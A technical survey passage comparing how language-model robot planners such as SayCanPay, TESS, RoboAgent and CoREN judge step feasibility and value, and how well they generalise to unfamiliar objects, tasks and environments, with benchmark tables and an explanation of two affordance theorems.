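Siva and colleagues tested the fallback on familiar properties and new kinds of object. Sending the uncertain judgements, fewer than 20% of the total, to GPT-5.4 raised A4D's accuracy from 86.3% to 93%. GPT-5.4 was right on 79% of this test overall, so sending it a random fifth would have lowered accuracy slightly. The uncertain cases must therefore have contained a large share of A4D's errors. If GPT-5.4 was also right on 79% of those cases, A4D alone would have been right on about 46% of them and about 96% of the rest.

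The fallback is also much faster on average than always using the larger model. A4D takes 22 milliseconds per judgement and GPT-5.4 takes about 2,650, so calling GPT-5.4 for a fifth of judgements gives an average of roughly 550 milliseconds.

This is good evidence that uncertainty can direct a fallback, but it comes from the easier kind of unfamiliarity. Siva and colleagues did not measure the fallback on new properties, where A4D is wrong about 40% of the time and a fallback would be most useful. A4D could match GPT-5.4 there only if its uncertainty flagged a large share of those errors. They fitted the conversion to probabilities on familiar properties, so it may not hold for new ones, and they acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee. The check did work on a new property in one demonstration, in which the robot had to climb stairs. Every known property gave an uncertain result, and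 the larger model proposed "traversable" as a new one.

The team relies mainly on further training to handle new properties. Training on sixteen labelled examples raised average accuracy on a new property from about 70% to over 92%. Larger updates made the model forget earlier learning, and after three rounds of training on all the available examples, accuracy on the original properties had fallen from 98.5% to 57.9%. The study did not measure whether better judgements lead to more successful plans.

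### When no familiar step is left

A planner that rejects unfamiliar steps can succeed only if a familiar step can do the job, and in a new kitchen there may not be one. Text2Motion reports a planning failure if the filter removes every candidate. This is often the right response for a robot that could break something, but it leaves the robot without a plan and doesn't make the models generalise better. Even if the filter rarely rejects a usable step by mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake grows with the length of the plan.

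The planner could instead reject the score and keep the step, leaving the choice to the language model. In SayCanPay's blocks-in-bowls task, Flan-T5 did far better on unfamiliar episodes without the feasibility model. A detector that switched off the feasibility model when it found new colours could have recovered most of the lost successes. Rejecting every step with a new colour would have left the planner almost no steps to choose from.

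Rejecting scores on unfamiliar inputs would have been harmful in BabyAI, where nearly all of Flan-T5's successes on unfamiliar episodes depended on the scorers. PIGINet also remained accurate on new objects. By contrast, Robometer failed on LIBERO's Goal suite even though its training data included that suite, so a familiarity test might not have flagged those inputs.

A planner therefore needs to estimate how likely the score is to be wrong and whether the language model would do better without it. Unfamiliarity is only a rough guide to whether the score is wrong, and it doesn't indicate whether the language model would do better alone. Both could be measured by running the language model with and without the scorer on a small set of solved episodes from the new environment, but these methods were meant to work without such data.

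## Replacing the trained scorer with pretrained or symbolic knowledge

SayCanPay (Hazra et al.) suggests three alternatives to judging feasibility and value with a model trained on a few hundred expert plans. A large language model could do the scoring, since it generalises better than BERT. Symbolic methods could replace the scores with explicit rules. The planner could also compare its current plan with stored plans that succeeded. PIGINet stayed accurate on new objects with features from CLIP, which gives some reason for optimism about pretrained knowledge.

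### A definition of feasibility across tasks

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) defines what it would mean for a feasibility judgement to hold across tasks. The definition starts from an "intent", which is the probability distribution over courses of events that the agent expects when it takes an action in a given state. The action is an affordance in that state if the expected distribution lies within a distance ζ of the real one. For example, picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room and would close without grasping it.

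The definition then adds a distribution of tasks. A set of affordances is robust if, for every state and action in it,

P( distance between expected and real outcome ≥ ζ, in a randomly drawn task ) ≤ δ

With ζ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, expectation and reality differ by less than 0.1 in at least 95% of tasks. Picking up an uncovered block should meet this condition, because it works whatever the goal is. Placing one block inside another probably won't, because few tasks include hollow blocks.

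The guarantee is only an average over the chosen distribution of tasks, a weakness it shares with conformal prediction. If purple blocks appear in 4% of tasks and the agent misjudges them every time, the set can still meet a δ of 0.05. In a workplace where half the tasks involve purple blocks, the same set would fail half the time.

### What the two theorems claim

The first theorem states that an agent that is good enough at long tasks must already contain an accurate model of what its available actions do. "Good enough" means that its chance of completing a task is within ζ of the best possible chance in at least a share 1 − δ of tasks.

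The proof works like a series of bets. The agent has to repeat one action n times from the same state, and wins if a certain outcome occurs at most k times or, alternatively, more than k times. Its first move commits it to one of the two. A competent agent picks the likelier, so raising k until its choice flips reveals roughly how often it expects the outcome. Dividing by n gives the probability. The bound on the error is

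P( error ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(nε) / (1 − ρ), with φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2 √( δ(1 − δ) )

When n is 100 and ζ is 0.1, φ is about 0.055. If δ is 0.01, the chance that the error reaches 0.105 is at most 0.04%. If δ is 0.1, that bound rises to 19%. These conditions are demanding because a task with 100 repetitions has 201 stages in the proof, while SayCanPay's expert plans average fewer than seven steps.

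The theorem also assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation, that it can get from any state to any other, and that at least one state has two available actions. Failures on different tasks must be independent, which wouldn't hold for a model that misjudges one colour wherever it appears. The proof varies the goals but keeps the workings of the environment fixed, so the theorem applies to new goals in a known environment. It assumes that the agent is competent and doesn't establish whether a particular language model is.

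The second theorem concerns search. Suppose that only one sequence of L actions solves a task, and that a planner tries random sequences until one works. With n possible actions per step, it needs n^L attempts on average. A shortlist of k actions per step reduces this to k^L. For five steps, that is 100,000 attempts with ten actions and 243 with three.

But the planner never succeeds if the shortlist leaves out an action the task requires. A near-zero feasibility score has almost the same effect in SayCanPay. Khetarpal and colleagues propose reserving a small share of the probability for actions outside the shortlist. If the shortlist lacks one of the five required actions in this example, the best share to reserve is 20%, and the planner needs about 6,900 attempts.

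A planner doesn't know the best share in advance, so the theorem describes an adaptive method that needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best share would. For five steps (L = 5), this factor is about 35, which raises the upper bound to about 245,000 attempts, worse than trying every action equally. For ten steps with one required action missing, the bound is about 45 times better than trying every action equally. The method must also be able to fail repeatedly and start again, which is easy in simulation but not for a robot handling glasses.

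### Feasibility errors with a perfect world model

In a separate test, Khetarpal and colleagues measured how feasibility errors affect a search when everything else is correct. A simulated arm had to stack three blocks. The planner used the simulator to predict the outcome of each action, so its world model was perfect, and a program supplied lists of feasible actions with varying accuracy. With a fixed search budget, performance fell as the lists became less accurate, and badly wrong lists led to what the paper calls "catastrophic failures". The results appear only in a plot. They support the view that a poor feasibility model alone can make a good planner fail, as seems to have happened to SayCanPay with Flan-T5 on blocks in bowls.

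The next experiment used a language model in place of both the simulator and the program. The instruction was to move blocks close to each other. In the "full" version, the language model predicted the outcome of any action the search tried. In the "partial" version, it first listed the feasible actions and predicted outcomes only for those. A third version took the list of feasible actions from a program that was always right.

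| Blocks and measure | Full | Partial | Partial, correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks, search score | 0.0 | 3.75 | 5.0 |
| 3 blocks, steps to finish | more than 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 blocks, calls to the language model | 40 | 43.25 | 15.75 |
| 5 blocks, search score | 0.09 | 0.22 | – |
| 5 blocks, reward when carried out | 0.79 | 1.56 | – |
| 7 blocks, reward when carried out | −0.84 | 0.21 | – |

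Listing the feasible actions first helped at every size, and a correct list helped more. But the test was very small, with one instruction, four runs per setting and four simulations per search. With seven blocks, the standard deviation of the partial version's reward was 0.62, three times its mean.

The language model judged feasibility with the help of four rules that the researchers wrote into its prompt. One rule is that a block can move only if its colour is present and nothing lies on top of it. The researchers used the same rules for three, five and seven blocks, so the experiment is mainly evidence that a language model can apply human-written rules to larger problems. It includes no trained scorer for comparison.

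### A language model as the source of value

A language model can also estimate how useful a step is. CoREN, the system presented in *LLM-Based Offline Learning for Embodied Agents via Consistency-Guided Reward Ensemble* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024), uses one for this only during training. A large language model scores every action in a set of recorded episodes, and a small agent with 117 million parameters learns from those scores by offline reinforcement learning. CoREN comes from the same university as WorMI and TMoW.

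A general model lacks information about the particular home it is used in. Given the task of watering the plants, it may rate the balcony and the living room as equally good places to start, even when the household keeps its flowerpot in the living room. CoREN tries to reduce such errors by computing three estimates for each action. The first is a majority vote over several differently worded prompts. The second discards votes from prompts that led to wrong answers to questions about the scene. The third discards a prompt's ratings if the actions it rated highly are judged not to complete the task together.

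A small network then learns how much weight to give each estimate so that the discounted sum of rewards over an episode matches the known result, success or failure. The data cover 25 VirtualHome tasks, with one expert episode per task and failed episodes made by inserting random actions.

The test used 250 new instructions for the same 25 tasks, half of them detailed and half abstract. In a second test, the important objects were in new places. The table gives success rates as percentages.

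| System | Detailed, original places | Detailed, new places | Abstract, original places | Abstract, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoREN | 66.4 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 45.0 |
| Reward from one prompt, by majority vote | 43.2 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| SayCan with Gemini | 72.0 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| ProgPrompt with Gemini | 72.8 | 25.0 | 32.0 | 14.6 |
| LLM-Planner with Gemini | 55.2 | 45.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

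CoREN lost far less performance than SayCan when objects moved, but its weights had first been retrained on some episodes relabelled to show which would still succeed with the new layout, so it already had information about the new cases. The simpler agent in the second row had no such information, and it lost 8 points on detailed instructions and 10 on abstract ones, compared with CoREN's 6 and 13. It is therefore unclear whether the retrained weights explain CoREN's advantage over SayCan.

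Learned feasibility scores don't fully explain SayCan's drop of nearly 60 points, because ProgPrompt, which has a language model write the plan as a program and uses no trained scorer, lost 48 points in the same test. LLM-Planner, the closest of these systems to the idea of using stored successful plans, lost only 9 points on detailed instructions. However, it doesn't compute a score from those plans, and it could draw on relabelled successes from the new layout. With abstract instructions, it almost never succeeded, wherever the objects were.

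The choice of language model mattered more than any other part of CoREN. The agent succeeded on about 66% of detailed instructions with Gemini 1.0 Pro or GPT-4 Turbo as the estimator, but on only 12% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Current models are much stronger than all of these, but they would still lack the facts about a particular home. Lee and colleagues also expect problems when the environment keeps changing after training. Their test contains no new tasks.

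### The same facts in a prompt and in a planner

Giving a language model facts about feasibility in its prompt does not necessarily help it. *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl and colleagues, 2024) gave the same information to a language model and to a classical planner, which searches for a sequence of actions using formal rules about what each action requires and changes.

An affordance here is a property of a kind of object, so a knife affords cutting and a cup affords drinking. ChatGPT supplied these properties by answering yes-or-no questions about each kind of object. When GPT-4 was used on 70 test objects, 87% of the affordances it listed were correct, and it found 91% of those it should have. The system converts the answers into rules such as "the robot can pour into anything that affords holding liquid". The language model translates the user's request into a formal goal, and the classical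 planner finds the steps. The table gives the share of SayCan's instructions for which each version planned successfully.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model plans alone | 14% | 66% |
| Language model plans, with affordances in the prompt | 12% | 59% |
| Classical planner | 34% | 78% |
| Classical planner, with correction of faulty goals | 40% | 98% |

Adding affordances to GPT-4's prompt lowered its success by 7 points. The drop could be chance because the test used only about a hundred instructions, but the added information gave no general advantage. Birr and colleagues suggest that the affordances distracted the model, since they took up nearly half of the prompt. The classical planner can't miss a precondition, because it checks every one before every step.

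Correcting faulty goals accounts for the last 20 points. Asked to pick up an apple and move it to the trash, GPT-4 wrote a goal in which the apple was in the robot's hand and in the trash can at once. A program detected the contradiction and sent back an error message. GPT-4 then removed the first condition.

The 98% is little evidence of how well the rules match a real kitchen, because the tests applied the planner's own action rules to a symbolic scene. That left only the language model's goals to test. The model wrote the right goal for every simple request in a second set of instructions, but for only 47% of implicit ones, such as "I am thirsty". On real robots, the system planned 15 of 20 requests successfully, and most failures came from detecting objects that weren't there or from failed grasps.

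### Rules that a language model writes once

AutoGPT+P takes each action's preconditions and effects from the robot's hand-defined skills. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write them instead. GPT-4.1 writes two short Python functions for each type of action in VirtualHome. One checks whether the action is possible in a given state, and the other updates the state with the action's effects. The model writes all the functions in a single call, with one hand-written pair as an example, and the planner reuses them in every episode.

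For each task, a language model turns the instruction into conditions, such as "the mug is clean" and "the mug is on the table". The agent explores until it has seen every object that the conditions mention. Then it searches for a plan with A*, ranking each partial plan by

steps so far + 3 × conditions not yet met

Here the second term serves the same purpose as SayCanPay's value model. It needs no training plans and, unlike SayCanPay's discounted targets, doesn't shrink towards zero when the goal is far away. But it is crude, because it assumes that every unmet condition takes three steps to meet.

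At the first step of an average task, the simulator allows 175,800 combinations of action and object. Restricting them to relevant objects leaves 83, and the feasibility functions reduce these to 4. A language model then discards actions that are possible but pointless, which leaves 2.

Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 tasks in apartments that were not in the training data, with separate groups for new kinds of object and new types of task. The table gives success rates as percentages. ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and LID is a language model fine-tuned to output the next action.

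| System | Familiar | New objects | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS, no training | 85.1 | 71.4 | 74.7 |
| TESS, three modules fine-tuned | 87.2 | 72.0 | 70.3 |
| Whole plan by GPT-4.1, full view of the home | 75.5 | 46.0 | 73.4 |
| ReAct, no training | 55.2 | 21.7 | 53.7 |
| LID, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 48.4 | 53.4 |

The untrained systems never learned from the familiar tasks, so they serve as a control for difficulty. All of them did much worse with new objects, because tasks with more objects are harder and more likely to include a new one. TESS's 14-point loss with new objects therefore reflects harder tasks, and its fine-tuned version lost only one point more. Fine-tuning was more clearly harmful on new tasks, where the fine-tuned LID lost 21 points and the untrained ReAct lost fewer than 2.

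TESS without training also lost 10 points on new tasks, more than the other two untrained systems, and did no better than GPT-4.1 writing the whole plan. GPT-4.1 had an advantage in that comparison because it received a full description of the home, while TESS had to explore. Even so, explicit rules helped much more clearly on complicated tasks than on new ones.

### Why rules transfer and what they require

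A rule transfers to a new colour because it contains a variable where the training examples had particular colours. In BabyAI, the condition for opening a locked door could read:

the agent faces the door, holds a key, and colour(key) = colour(door)

This works for purple even if nobody anticipated that colour, whereas a trained scorer may have memorised the colour pairs in its training plans.

Rules transfer to longer plans for a different reason. TESS updates its representation of the world's state after each action and checks the next action against it, so the tenth step needs the same check as the first. SayCanPay's feasibility model has no such representation and relies only on the list of past actions. Longer plans still take more computation to search for, and an error in an effect rule carries over to every later step.

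In return, the rules have to be right. Xu and colleagues measured this by replacing parts of TESS with correct versions:

| Version of TESS | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As built, without training | 80.0% |
| Correct goal conditions | 82.0% |
| Correct goal conditions and correct rules | 92.5% |
| The same, with unlimited search | 100% |

Faulty rules lowered performance more than five times as much as faulty goals did. GPT-4.1 had left out exceptions, for instance that an agent with both hands full can't handle anything else, that a running dishwasher won't open, and that an appliance must be plugged in before it will switch on. Such errors recur in every home, but a person can find them in the code and correct each with a line or two, which isn't possible when a BERT model scores purple bowls wrongly.

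Perception also has to be accurate. If the camera registers purple as blue, a rule that compares colours will give a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty. When TESS worked from images in EmbodiedBench's household tasks, it scored 72% on long tasks, against 54% for GPT-4o planning directly. But it scored only 34% against GPT-4o's 46% on instructions that identify objects by appearance, and 42% against 52% on those that identify them by position. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower scores mainly to the goal translation, which uses the instruction but not the scene.

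Preconditions also can't express how reliably a particular gripper holds an object, so a planner still needs data from the robot for that. TESS assumes that actions always have the effect its rules predict, and that all available actions are specified in advance.

### One model that proposes and judges

In some recent planners, a single model does both jobs. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) uses one vision-language model with 3 billion parameters as a scheduler and, with different prompts, for the five abilities the scheduler calls on. These are suggesting where to look for an object, locating it in the image, describing its state, turning a command into actions, and reporting whether the last actions worked and, if not, why. *RoboAgent* judges steps by describing the scene before acting and checking the result afterwards, and never scores candidate steps.

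RoboAgent's training also addresses a weakness in SayCanPay's, which used only successful plans. After training on expert episodes, RoboAgent attempted the training tasks itself, and the simulator's internal records supplied the right answers for the situations it got into, including failures. On the image version of ALFWorld, this raised success from 44.8% to 73.1%, and a final stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 77.6%. Adding reworded expert data instead of the data from RoboAgent's own attempts gave 41.8%.

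RoboAgent handled familiar kinds of chore in new rooms very well. On the text version of ALFWorld, it succeeded in 92.1% of seen episodes and 94.0% of unseen ones. The unseen episodes may be slightly easier, because GPT-4o, without any training on the task, also rose from 78.6% to 83.6%. RoboAgent's gain was about 3 points smaller than GPT-4o's, a difference well within the noise for some 140 episodes per set.

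In EB-Habitat, a different simulator with other objects, actions and kinds of task, RoboAgent succeeded in only 22.3% of episodes, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o. Two other models fine-tuned on the same family of household tasks reached 20% and 22%. Removing the separate scorer therefore moves the problem of unfamiliar inputs to the fine-tuned planner.

*ABot-ER* (2026) presents a 9-billion-parameter model that writes plans, answers questions about a scene and marks the points where a robot should act. It also judges from video whether the robot placed a block or dropped it, and a separate program uses that judgment to decide whether to continue, retry or plan again. These skills don't always improve together. Between the last development round and the released version, the average score for locating points rose from 66.1 to 67.1, while the score for long plans fell from 45.6 to 41.6.

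*ABot-ER*'s development also shows how easily a score on supposedly unseen tasks can mislead. In one round, the reported 100% success rate on EB-ALFRED covered only the first 12 of 300 episodes, and the correct figure was 27%. An audit then found official test episodes in the training data, so the 27% was not a fair measure of performance on unseen tasks either. The team removed three whole data sources, with 23,565 records, before building the next version. It noticed the problem because scores on the other two planning benchmarks hadn't improved in the same way.

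### Whether a separate scorer still helps

The available comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding a trained scorer to planners like these. Xu and colleagues list one ALFWorld system, LAC, in which a learned critic guides the language model's choices. LAC succeeded in 84.0% of unseen episodes, 10 percentage points below RoboAgent, and TESS reached 98.5% on the same set. But the three systems use different language models and training data, so these results don't show whether the critic improved or reduced LAC's success rate.

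TESS tests a separate judgement of usefulness more directly, although a language model makes that judgement instead of a trained scorer. Letting the language model discard pointless actions raised success from 78.5% to 80.0% and cut the average search from 112 steps to 55. When the rules are correct, a value model may therefore help mainly by shortening the search.

A trained scorer could help more where the planner is weak, as RoboAgent is in EB-Habitat. But training the scorer would require data from that simulator, which could also be used to fine-tune the planner.
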